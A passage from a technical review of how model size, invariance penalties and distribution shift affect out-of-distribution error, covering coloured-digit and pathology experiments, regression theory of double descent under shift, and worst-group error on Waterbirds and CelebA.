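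The conditions of the first proposition can hold only if each class is equally common in every domain. If p(z) is identical at two hospitals, any final layer flags the same share of patients at both. The pneumonia rates in the data of Zech and colleagues are 34.2% and 1.2%, so the layer's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points. Galstyan and colleagues therefore advise against enforcing this kind of invariance when class frequencies differ between domains. The proof of the second proposition does not require equal class frequencies, because it treats each class separately.

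Both propositions apply only to exact invariance, so they don't show how much error rises when a network becomes slightly less invariant. A network can also be accurate without being invariant. A higher d₁′ in a wider network therefore doesn't imply a higher error.

### Coloured digits and the independence penalty

For the sweep, the researchers used a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They split the images into five domains, with three for training, one for validation and one for testing. Each image has 50 colour channels instead of the usual three, so a "colour" is a list of 50 numbers. In each domain, every digit has its own random colour. A 5 might have one colour in the first domain and an unrelated one in the second.

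A network can classify every training image by colour alone, since each colour belongs to only one digit. In an unseen domain the colours are new, so only the digit's shape helps. This makes shape the core feature and colour the spurious one.

The study is unclear about how many digits it used. It mentions three colours per domain, one for each digit, but an appendix discusses the digit 1, which was not among the three digits in the original dataset. The number of digits determines how the results compare with chance. For most methods, error on the validation domain was usually above 80%. An error of 80% is worse than guessing among three digits (67%) but slightly better than guessing among ten (90%).

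With these methods, underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, and nearly all the error came from misalignment and classifier non-invariance. Low inseparability on this dataset is weak evidence that a network has learned anything about shape, because each digit has a single colour within the unseen domain too, so a final layer fitted to that domain could separate the digits by colour.

The one method that worked adds a penalty for domain information to ordinary training. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, had introduced it along with the original coloured digits. The network minimizes

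−(average of log p(y | z)) + β · HSIC(c, [z, y]),

where c is the domain and [z, y] is the representation together with the label. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. It compares examples in pairs, and is large when pairs that are alike in one quantity tend to be alike in the other. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

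The label appears in the penalty because the aim is to remove only the domain information that the label doesn't already carry. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

I(z : c | y) = I(c : {z, y}) − I(c : y).

The last term depends only on the data, so reducing the dependence between c and the pair {z, y} reduces the domain information left in z once the label is known. HSIC replaces the mutual information, which is hard to compute.

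With a small convolutional network and β close to 1, all the domains became indistinguishable, including the unseen one. Test error was 9%, the same as training error. At β = 0.1, error on the unseen domain stayed above 70% throughout training. With β well above 1, the representations collapsed toward a single point, and the network could not fit even its training data.

### The sweep over six widths

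Galstyan and colleagues then trained ResNet18s with k = 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on the coloured digits, keeping β = 1. They report that larger networks fit the training set better but have worse invariance between training and test domains, measured by d₁′. They plot all four parts of the error at each width, but comment only on the fit to the training data.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one penalty weight. The researchers report training all models for ten epochs, compared with 4,000 in Nakkiran's main experiment. By their count of about 1,200 images per domain, each network processed some 36,000 images during training, compared with 200 million in Nakkiran's runs. They used Nakkiran's networks, but their result is not an example of double descent. They don't identify an interpolation threshold, estimate effective model complexity or describe a peak in error.

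They also describe no sweep without the penalty, so the effect might come from width itself or from its interaction with the penalty. A penalty weight of 1 suited the small network, but a larger network may need a different value, as the best weight decay changed with model size in the language models of Kim and colleagues. A penalty can also lose its effect once a network interpolates its training data.

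Training speed is another possible explanation. In the 2020 experiments, a single penalized network first learned to classify digits about equally well in familiar colours, new colours and swapped colours (the training colours assigned to different digits), with accuracy of up to 95%. Later it began to overfit to the training colours. The version with the highest accuracy on the training colours scored 100% on them, 79.8% on new colours and 34.3% on swapped colours. The version chosen for its accuracy on new colours scored about 96% on all three. If wider networks start overfitting sooner, comparing all of them after ten epochs would show better fit and less invariance at larger widths, even if each network passes through the same stages.

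The measure of invariance may itself depend on width. The last hidden layer of these ResNet18s has 8k units at width k, so the domain classifier has 16 inputs for the narrowest network and 512 for the widest. More inputs can make domains easier to tell apart even when no single unit differs more between them. As an illustration that is not from the study, suppose two domains differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every unit, and the units vary independently. The best linear classifier then identifies the domain with accuracy Φ(0.1√m), where m is the number of units and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is 66% with 16 units and 99% with 512.

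Units in a real network are correlated, so the effect would be smaller. It would still be more than an artefact, because the network's final layer has access to the same 512 units and could use the same domain information. But the rise in d₁′ does not show that individual features are more domain-specific in wider networks. Reducing every representation to 16 dimensions before fitting the domain classifier would help separate the two explanations.

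### Whether less invariance means more error

On the coloured digits, Galstyan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between d₁′ and error on the validation domain for most methods, so networks that represented the new domain differently tended to make more mistakes on it. For the HSIC method, which they used in the width sweep, the correlation was only 0.05.

That correlation pools networks trained with every penalty weight, including those whose representations had collapsed, which were highly invariant and highly inaccurate. More invariance came with less error up to β = 1 and with more error beyond it. The coefficient averages over these two trends, so it does not show that invariance was irrelevant to the penalized networks. The sweep kept β at 1, where the small network did well, so some loss of invariance there could plausibly have raised the error.

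*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a similar pattern on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. As the weight on invariance increased, the domains became steadily harder to tell apart, and they were almost indistinguishable at a weight of 10. Accuracy on the unseen domain peaked at a weight of 0.01 and collapsed at the largest weights.

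On Camelyon17, the lymph-node patches from five hospitals, Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between d₁′ and error. Many of the methods, including ERM, made the representations more invariant after the first few epochs. Inseparability at the unseen hospitals began to vary widely only after that, both during training and between runs that were identical except for the random seed. This suggested that the networks might be losing useful information as they became more invariant.

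The researchers ran the frozen-network experiment described earlier to test whether a good final layer on richer features would do better. They compared a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet photographs with BYOL, a method that does not use labels, with a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch.

| Features and training method | Error at validation hospital | Error at test hospital |
|---|---|---|
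| DenseNet-121 from scratch, ERM | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, ERM | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, ERM without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, spectral decoupling (penalizes large output scores) | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, GroupDRO (minimizes the worst domain's loss) | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Frozen ResNet-50, invariant risk minimization (seeks one final layer that is best in every domain) | 14.7% | 8.1% |

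With frozen features, every method had lower error at both unseen hospitals, although the hospitals remained easy to tell apart. The gain was much smaller at the validation hospital, where most of the difference between methods also appeared. The estimated minimum error for any shared final layer at that hospital was 12.3%, but ERM without weight decay reached 9.7%. This estimate came from a fitted logistic regression, which can miss the true optimum, so the sizes of the four parts are approximate.

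The two networks had different numbers of trainable weights, which is another reason not to credit the improvement to the lack of invariance. The published version states that the causal link between poor representations and invariance "is not clear". *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also warns that, for pretrained networks, ImageNet's images and labels may resemble the test domain. This matters less here because BYOL does not use the labels and ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs.

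Other pretrained networks also keep much domain information. In *What's in a Latent?* (2025), a small classifier identified an image's PACS domain with 98.3% accuracy from the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP is nevertheless known for its robustness to distribution shift.

Domain information can hurt out-of-distribution generalization even when it is unrelated to the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed two-layer ReLU networks trained on data where core features predict the label perfectly and background features are independent of it. They proved that SGD makes the network learn the background features too. Its hidden units tend to respond more to one class than the other, so updates that strengthen a core feature also strengthen any background features present. The network does well on the training distribution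 but fails when the background changes. Linear networks in the same setting don't have this problem.

Whether domain information causes errors may depend on how strongly it shapes the representation. De Jong and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each pathology patch and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that came from its hospital. This ratio was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only one of the ten models with a ratio above 1. A linear classifier could recover the hospital from both models with high accuracy, so a measure like d₁′ would barely distinguish them. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2's features chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that wrong type came from the same hospital as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

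Results from a larger set of pathology models support this distinction. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* describes tests on three datasets, including Camelyon, in which linear classifiers could use any model's features to correctly identify the source hospital of most patches. But *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 models and finds that a measure based on the geometry of their representations closely tracks how much classifiers built on them rely on shortcuts. The lack of correlation on Camelyon17 may therefore be due to the choice of measure as well as the data.

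### Other experiments on size

No later study appears to have repeated the sweep. The closest comparison is a slightly older paper, *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2019), which varied the size of the feature extractor in domain adaptation. In that setting, training also uses unlabelled images from the new domain, and a penalty pushes the network to represent both domains alike.

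They bound the error on the new domain by a sum of four terms:

new-domain error ≤ training-domain error + latent divergence + embedding complexity + λ.

Latent divergence measures how differently the two domains are represented. Embedding complexity measures how much the available feature extractors can disagree on the new domain while agreeing on the training domain. λ is small if some network in the family does well on both domains. A richer family of feature extractors can reduce latent divergence and λ, but it increases embedding complexity. In the paper's toy example, a flexible feature extractor aligns the two domains perfectly but places each class of the new domain on top of the opposite class of the training domain, so every prediction on the new domain is wrong. A linear feature extractor can't do this, so it leaves a slight mismatch between the domains and gets the labels right.

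Their results on digits, product reviews and photographs of objects agreed with the bound. As they added layers to the feature extractor, error on the new domain fell and then rose. On two of the digit tasks, error with the deepest extractor was 19.8% and 8.8% above its value at the best depth. Width had less effect than depth, and adding seven layers after the feature extractor changed the error by only 0.9%. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), a later version of the work, also reports that error on the training domain was much less sensitive to size.

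In Chuang's bound, larger feature extractors make the domains more alike, but in the width sweep, larger networks made them less alike. At least part of this difference comes from the penalties. Chuang's penalty uses images from the new domain, so extra capacity can go into aligning that domain with the training domain. The HSIC penalty uses only the training domains and does not constrain how the network represents a new one. Error on the new domain can rise in either case. Bounds of this type may not predict actual errors well. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2022) tested the theory that Chuang's bound builds on and found that it did not tightly explain how a large number of ERM models performed on new domains.

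Size looks more helpful in comparisons between pretrained networks, but these networks differ in more than size. *PEER pressure* (2025) replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18 on PACS, and ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on two other datasets. Accuracy on unseen domains improved each time, though it fluctuated slightly more during training. All the networks had been pretrained on the same ImageNet data, and ResNet-18 has only about a fifth as many parameters as AlexNet, so the gain on PACS came from its deeper and better design.

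*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of twelve pathology models and two ResNets. It created shifts by grouping similar patches and testing on groups left out of training. Parameter count correlated weakly with performance on these groups (0.22, p = 0.096). Performance improved slightly up to about 600 million parameters, then levelled off or declined a little. The amount of training data seems to matter more. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which robustness to differences between hospitals had a correlation of 0.692 with training set size.

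## Regression models solved exactly under a changed test distribution

Galstyan and colleagues did not locate an interpolation threshold in their width sweep, so their experiment does not show whether the double-descent curve still appears when the domain changes. For linear regression, a short formula gives the whole curve, and one can calculate directly how a shift changes it.

### The curve without a shift

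Suppose each example has d inputs that vary independently with variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of these inputs plus noise. A regression estimates the d weights from n examples. Let g = d/n, the number of parameters per training example. If g is below 1, a single set of weights fits the data best. If g is above 1, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the regression takes the minimum-norm one. For large n and d, the expected squared error on new data is

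noise × g/(1 − g) when g < 1,

signal × (1 − 1/g) + noise/(g − 1) when g > 1.

Here "signal" is the part of the label's variance that comes from the inputs, and "noise" is the rest. The error excludes noise in the test labels, which no model could predict. In *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, Li and Sonthalia (2025) derive a more general formula that reduces to this one and note that it agrees with an earlier result by Hastie and colleagues.

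Below the threshold, the fitted weights are right on average, so all the error comes from noise. As g approaches 1, the training inputs barely vary in some directions, and fitting the noise there requires very large weights. Above the threshold, n examples determine only n of the d directions, and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on the others. On average, it keeps a fraction 1/g of each true weight. The lost signal adds error, while the error from noise falls as g grows.

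With a signal of 4 and noise of 1, the error is 1 at g = 0.5, 9 at g = 0.9, 10.4 at g = 1.1 and 3 at g = 2. It then rises slowly toward 4, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The second descent therefore ends at g = 2 and stays above the error at g = 0.5.

This example has no first descent because every model contains the true rule. A larger g means more inputs for the same number of examples, with the same total signal spread across those inputs.

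### New inputs, same relation

Now suppose a covariate shift changes the variances of the test inputs but not the true weights. The test error is the sum over directions of the squared weight error multiplied by the test variance in that direction. If the training inputs vary equally in all directions and the true signal is equally likely to point in any of them, the expected squared weight error is the same in every direction. The shift then multiplies the whole curve by the average test variance. If that average is 2, the errors above become 2, 18, 20.7 and 6, and the peak stays in the same place.

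If the training inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the multiplier depends on where the shift falls. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, show that below the threshold the expected error is

noise × d/(n − d − 1) × average of (test variance / training variance),

with the average taken over the main directions of the training data. Suppose a third of these directions have training variance 2 and the rest have 1/2, and that at test time the variances are 1/3 and 4/3. The overall variance is unchanged, but the error is 1.83 times as high, because the test data now vary most where the training data said least about the weights. The factor d/(n − d − 1), which produces the rise toward the threshold, does not involve the test distribution at all.

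### When the relation reverses

Covariate shift leaves out cases like the pneumonia scans, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. An extreme version is a test domain in which every true weight has the opposite sign. Below the threshold, the fitted weights are then wrong by twice their true value on average, which adds four times the signal to the error. Above it, the fitted weights are smaller, so less goes wrong:

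4 × signal + noise × g/(1 − g) when g < 1,

signal × (1 + 3/g) + noise/(g − 1) when g > 1.

The table gives the results of both calculations, again with a signal of 4 and noise of 1.

| Parameters per example (g) | No shift | Average test variance doubled | True weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
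| Model that always predicts zero | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Between g = 0.5 and g = 4, the error under reversal falls from 17 to 7.3 and the gap between the two domains shrinks from 16 to 4, while the error in the original domain more than triples. The error under reversal falls only because the larger model's predictions are closer to zero, and a model that always predicts zero has an even lower error. The larger model has learned nothing about the new domain, so the smaller error and gap don't show that larger models are more robust.

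If only some of the weights reverse, and they carry a share s of the signal, the signal term above the threshold becomes signal × (1 − (1 − 4s)/g). This term falls as the model grows if s is above one quarter and rises if s is below it. So even in this simple model, increasing size can help or hurt under shift.

### Adding random features

Adding parameters to a random-features model does not change the inputs, so it is closer to widening a network. Tripuraneni and colleagues solved this model for normally distributed inputs whose variances and correlations change at test time, while the true linear relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. In their analysis, the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features all grow in proportion.

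With ReLU features and half as many inputs as training examples, the error peaked near the threshold at every plotted strength of shift, whether the shift made prediction harder or easier. The peak came from variance, the scatter of predictions around their average over many retrainings, rather than from bias, the error of that average prediction. Simulations with 512 inputs closely matched the calculated curves.

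Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift hard if it moves variance toward directions in which the training inputs varied little. They prove that if the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged and training uses no *ridge penalty* (the regression version of weight decay), adding features past the threshold never increases the error on either distribution. If the shift is hard, adding features also never widens the gap between the two errors.

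The two errors are linearly related past the threshold. The reason is visible in their formula. If F is the number of features per training example, each error has the form

A + B/(F − 1),

where A and B depend on the test distribution but not on F. As F varies, plotting one error against the other gives a straight line. Its slope is at least 1 for a hard shift, so an improvement on the original distribution brings an equal or larger one on the shifted data. Similar lines appear in tests of real image classifiers. In this model, however, the relation is far from linear below the threshold.

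In the same formula, widening the model from F = 2 to F = 11 removes nine tenths of the B term and leaves A unchanged. Most of the benefit therefore comes soon after the peak, and some error under shift remains no matter how many features the model has.

Tuning the ridge penalty can remove the peak, but under shift the result depends on the data used for tuning. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best penalty for the shifted distribution at each size, the error never rose as they added features. When they chose it for the training distribution, as a developer without data from the new domain would have to, some hard shifts still produced a peak. This peak was no longer at the interpolation threshold, and they suspect it has a different cause. For very wide models, the two choices of penalty converge.

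These guarantees do not extend to every covariate shift. If the shift also changes the overall scale of the inputs, the bias can rise and fall several times as features are added, with some activation functions. The set-up also contains no spurious correlation that holds in training but fails on the test distribution. In this high-dimensional limit, the model can learn only the linear part of any relation.

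### Natural and adversarial shifts

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study random ReLU features with a nonlinear true relation. At test time, they shift each input by a random displacement that is independent of the original input, and the label follows from the shifted input by the same rule as before. They measure the worst error over all displacements up to a given strength.

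They work in a setting where overfitting is *benign*, meaning that the model fits the noise in its training labels exactly, yet its error on the training distribution still approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. This can happen when the inputs have a great many low-variance directions, because the model can absorb the noise there with little effect on new predictions. Under the displacement, the extra error does not go away. With p inputs and m random features, their lower bound on it is proportional to

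noise × shift strength × (p/m + share of the total variance in low-variance directions).

Doubling the number of features halves the first term in the bracket and leaves the second unchanged. Averaging several independently built models also reduces the part of the error that depends on p/m, so it helps little once m is much larger than p.

The upper bound has a similar form, with an extra term for how steeply the true relation changes. Since the two bounds have different unspecified constants, they do not prove that each added feature lowers the error. In simulations with 40 inputs and 40 training examples, the error under displacement did fall as the number of features grew. But the theorem requires far more inputs than examples, allowing only two examples for 40 inputs, so these simulations fall outside the proof's conditions.

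Extra features can reduce the harm from random displacements, but this result depends on the displacement being unrelated to the fitted model. An adversary can choose a displacement for each input that exploits the weights the model used to absorb noise. Hao and colleagues cite a proof by Hao and Zhang that the error under such attacks grows without limit as the training set grows, even when ordinary error is nearly optimal, and that more parameters make the problem worse.

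### High-variance and low-variance directions

Image data usually have a few directions with high variance and a long tail of directions with low variance. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyse linear regression on inputs of this kind, again under conditions that allow benign overfitting. Let k be the number of high-variance directions and R the effective number of low-variance ones. Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of the first group by α and that of the second by β. Leaving out constants, the error per unit of label noise is about

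k/n + n/R without the shift, and α × k/n + β × n/R with it.

One of their simulations used 60 examples and 10 high-variance directions, with α = 2 and β = 0.1. For 100 inputs, the formula gives an error of about 0.83 without the shift and 0.40 with it, so the model does better on the shifted data. For 1,010 inputs, it gives 0.23 and 0.34, so the model does worse on the shifted data. The simulated curves crossed in the same way as the number of inputs grew.

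The larger model has the lower error on both distributions, even though the shift lowers the smaller model's error and raises the larger model's. Adding low-variance directions increases R, which protects against shifts in those directions, but the benefit of size is limited because the term α × k/n does not depend on R.

Mallinar and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs. They fitted linear models to two groups of CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 pixel values per image, and tested them on images altered with both blur and noise. Blur reduces variance, and noise adds it in the low-variance directions. With 500 training images, far past the threshold, the models did better on the altered images than on the originals. With 2,000 images, closer to the threshold, the added noise hurt accuracy. The true relation between pixels and labels is not linear, so the pattern does not depend on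 all of the theory's assumptions.

### Denoising images from another dataset

The clearest measurements of double descent on shifted data come from image denoising. In *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023) trained linear models, the simplest kind of denoising autoencoder, to recover clean images from noisy ones. They trained on CIFAR images and tested on CIFAR, STL10 (another set of object photographs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On all three test sets, the error peaked where the number of training images equalled the number of pixel values in each image.

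Their explanation shows why the test images make so little difference. The error has two parts. One depends on how well the model W reconstructs clean test images, and the other is

test noise variance × (sum of the squared entries of W) / d,

where d is the number of pixel values. The second part does not involve the clean test images. Near the threshold the entries of W become very large, so the model amplifies whatever noise it receives, whether the picture shows a dog or a house number.

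When Kausik and colleagues reduced all the images to between 25 and 150 principal components of the CIFAR data, their formula matched the measured error to within 1% on average. The match was looser on full images, but the peak remained. Choosing the best amount of training noise did not remove the peak either. They kept d fixed and varied the number of training images, so the curves show that more data can raise error on a new dataset. The curves bear on model size only through the ratio of d to the number of training images.

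They also tried a classification task in which both the inputs and the relation to be learned changed. The squared error still peaked at the threshold, but classification accuracy did not always dip there. Whether double descent is visible on a shifted test set can therefore depend on whether a researcher plots squared error or accuracy.

### Spurious features without reweighting

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study how much a model trained in the ordinary way relies on a spurious feature. Each input has a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part correlated with the core part. They measure reliance by replacing the core part of an example with that of an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's new output and the original label. For example, a truck might replace the boat in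 a photograph with a blue background. If the output still leans toward "boat", the background must be responsible.

In linear regression with more examples than inputs and no penalty, reliance is zero on average because the fitted weights are correct on average. A ridge penalty changes this. For example, suppose a core input and a spurious input each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the label equals the core input, and data are unlimited. With no penalty, the core weight is 1 and the spurious weight is 0. With a penalty of 0.1 they are 0.81 and 0.14, and with a penalty of 1 they are 0.40 and 0.24. Splitting the weight between two correlated inputs keeps the sum of squared weights small, much as the maximum-margin classifier did with the stain's tint. A very large penalty pushes both weights toward zero.

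Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and core inputs that vary equally in all directions, the penalty with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in the range where a larger penalty still increases reliance. Tuning the penalty at the training hospitals would therefore leave some reliance on hospital marks, because the marks improve predictions at those hospitals.

They then show that a random-features model with many more features than examples makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a ridge penalty, even on shifted inputs. This hidden penalty is present even if the researcher sets the random-features model's own penalty to zero. With 400 core inputs, 400 spurious ones and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh activation function, and the model relied on the spurious inputs. For an activation function closer to a straight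 line, the hidden penalty was about 0.005 and the model barely relied on them.

A very large model can rely on a spurious feature that a small unpenalized regression would ignore on average. Adding features to a model that is already very wide should make little difference to this reliance, because when the explicit penalty is zero, the formula for the hidden penalty includes the activation function and the ratio of inputs to examples, but not the number of features. In their main experiments, Bombari and Mondelli varied the penalty and kept the width fixed.

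Spurious features are often much stronger than the ones in the reversal example, where every direction had the same variance. Li and Sonthalia add a *spike*, one direction along which the inputs vary far more than along the others. A tint that colours a whole slide would be a feature of this kind. Without a spike, a model with four parameters per example keeps a quarter of each true weight. A calculation consistent with their formula shows that along a spike it keeps a fraction

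(γ + 1)/(γ + g),

where γ is the extra variance along the spike relative to the variance in any other direction. With γ = 99 and g = 4, that is 97%.

If the relation between the spike and the label reverses at test time, with all the signal along the spike and no noise, the error is about 3.9 times the variance of the label, compared with 1.75 times for the same model without a spike. At g = 40, the error with the spike is still about 3 times that variance. Larger models appeared robust in the reversal example because their weights shrank, and minimum-norm regression shrinks the weight on a strong feature last.

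Li and Sonthalia prove a more extreme result for spikes whose variance grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the label depends on the spike differently at test time, the error is infinite at every g other than 1. They call this catastrophic overfitting, but the label's variance also grows without limit. The label's variance also matters for interpreting one of their results without a shift. When the spike's relative variance equals g and the signal lies along the spike, the noise-free error grows roughly as g/4 but never exceeds a quarter of the label's variance.

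### Trained networks

Unlike these models, a trained network learns its own features. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems about networks whose features change slowly may explain why training converges for wide networks but not how they learn features.

Mallinar and colleagues compared their theory with three-layer ReLU networks trained on 200 examples. When each example had 2,000 inputs, the networks behaved like the linear model, and the shift predicted to help did lower their error. When each example had 20 inputs, both kinds of shift raised the error, though the one predicted to harm raised it more. Hidden layers of 512 and 2,048 units gave similar results in each case. Image networks trained to fit CIFAR-10 behaved like the networks with 20 inputs. The effect of the shifts depended on the number of inputs per example, which in a linear model is also the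 parameter count. Results about "larger" linear models may therefore have little bearing on wider networks.

Bombari and Mondelli trained an overparameterized two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. The network still relied substantially on the colour or background when trained with almost no weight decay. The same happens in the random-features model, but not in plain linear regression.

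Neither experiment measures error on shifted data as network width increases from below the interpolation threshold to above it. Both of Mallinar's widths are above the threshold, and Bombari and Mondelli used a single network size. The linear and random-features results suggest that a peak caused by fitting noise, as in Nakkiran's account, would also appear on shifted test data, because the fitted model has the same unstable weights regardless of the test data. These results give much less reason to expect error on the new domain to keep falling beyond the peak, since that depends on which features the larger network has learned and whether they still predict the label.

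## Hair colour and bird photographs: model size and error on rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues provide the clearest example of larger models doing better on average but worse where a correlation fails. They tested models of different sizes on two sets of photographs in which a spurious feature agrees with the label in all but a few images. Error on these exceptions rose with model size, on one dataset from 25.6% to more than 60%.

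### Two datasets with rare exceptions

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from other colours. Very few of the men are blond, so gender is a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the number of training images in each group.

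| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% |

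A rule based only on the background would classify 95% of the training birds correctly. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but gender is a weaker guide to hair colour because most of the women are not blond either.

Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group error, a model's highest error on any of the four groups. The model's error on any mixture of the groups can't exceed this number, so worst-group error is also its error under the worst subpopulation shift.

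For CelebA, they trained ten-layer image networks (ResNet10s) at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained random-features classifiers on the output, with 1 to 10,000 features.

Their main experiments used *reweighting*, which gives rare groups extra weight. Instead of the average loss, training minimizes

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / pᵢ,

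where pᵢ is the share of the training set that belongs to example i's group. Each group then contributes equally to the total. A waterbird on land counts for about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. This method requires group labels for the training images, but not for the images the model later classifies.

### Better on average, worse on the exceptions

With reweighting, the models with the lowest worst-group test error were too small to fit every training image. The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. On Waterbirds, the best classifier had 90 random features and worst-group errors of 17.7% on the training images and 26.6% on the test images. Larger models fitted every training image but did much worse on the rare groups in the test set.

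| Dataset and training | Worst-group test error, small models | Worst-group test error, interpolating models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighting | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| CelebA, ordinary training (ERM) | above 50% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |
| Waterbirds, ordinary training (ERM) | about 44% | about 44% |

Average error fell as models grew under both kinds of training. With ERM it was lowest in models far past the interpolation threshold, at 4.6% on CelebA (width 96) and 4.2% on Waterbirds (6,000 features). A developer who chose a model by average error would therefore have picked one that misclassified about half of the rare group.

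The interpolating models had the highest test error on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from those groups correctly. They fitted those training examples through patterns that did not carry over to new ones, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorizing.

Yet the small models had learned rules that worked fairly well for every group. A large model could in principle use such a rule and memorize only the images that the rule misclassifies, so capacity alone doesn't explain the higher error. The inductive bias of training must also contribute.

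### Why extra weight stops mattering

A small model can't fit every training example, so the weights on the examples affect which mistakes it makes. When a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land, a rule based on the background leads to a high training loss. A model that can fit every example makes no mistakes on the training set, so the weights have little effect.

The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, shows this in numbers. Let m be an example's score in the direction of its correct label. For large m the loss is about e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight ω gives

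ω e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln ω)).

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 62 ≈ 4.1 from the example's score. If a linear model can separate the classes, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the model's parameters. The scores grow without limit, so the fixed subtraction of 4.1 becomes negligible, and reweighted and ordinary training approach the same maximum-margin classifier.

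Strictly, this argument applies only to linear models, but the Waterbirds results fit it well. Reweighting helped only the small models, and the best interpolating model trained with it had almost the same worst-group error (42.4%) as ordinary training (about 44%).

### Memorizing a few exceptions or part of everything

Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model to explain why the maximum-margin classifier would use the background and not the bird. The model has three kinds of input. The core feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise. The spurious feature is an attribute (+1 or −1) plus noise, where the attribute equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The remaining inputs are pure noise. Enlarging the model means adding more noise inputs while keeping their combined squared length near a constant, S.

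With enough noise inputs, each example's noise is almost at right angles to every other example's. So in this model, a classifier can memorize an example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its weights, which changes its score on that example and almost no others. Raising that score by t this way adds t²/S to the squared norm of the weights.

Every training example needs a score of at least 1, and the maximum-margin classifier achieves this with the smallest weights. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature fits the majority directly and has to memorize just the exceptions. One that uses only the core feature works equally well for all groups, but because the feature is noisy, it has to memorize some fraction of every group. If n is the number of training examples and n_min the number of exceptions, the squared norms satisfy

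- with the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b × n_min/S,
- with the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ c × n/S,

where a, b and c are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

The proof constructs such a classifier with a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious feature. For majority examples, that feature is at least 0.8 in the direction of the label, so each score is at least 1.05. An exception's score can fall to −1.575, so memorization adds 2.61 to raise it above 1. These values make a about 1.7 and b about 6.8 in the bound.

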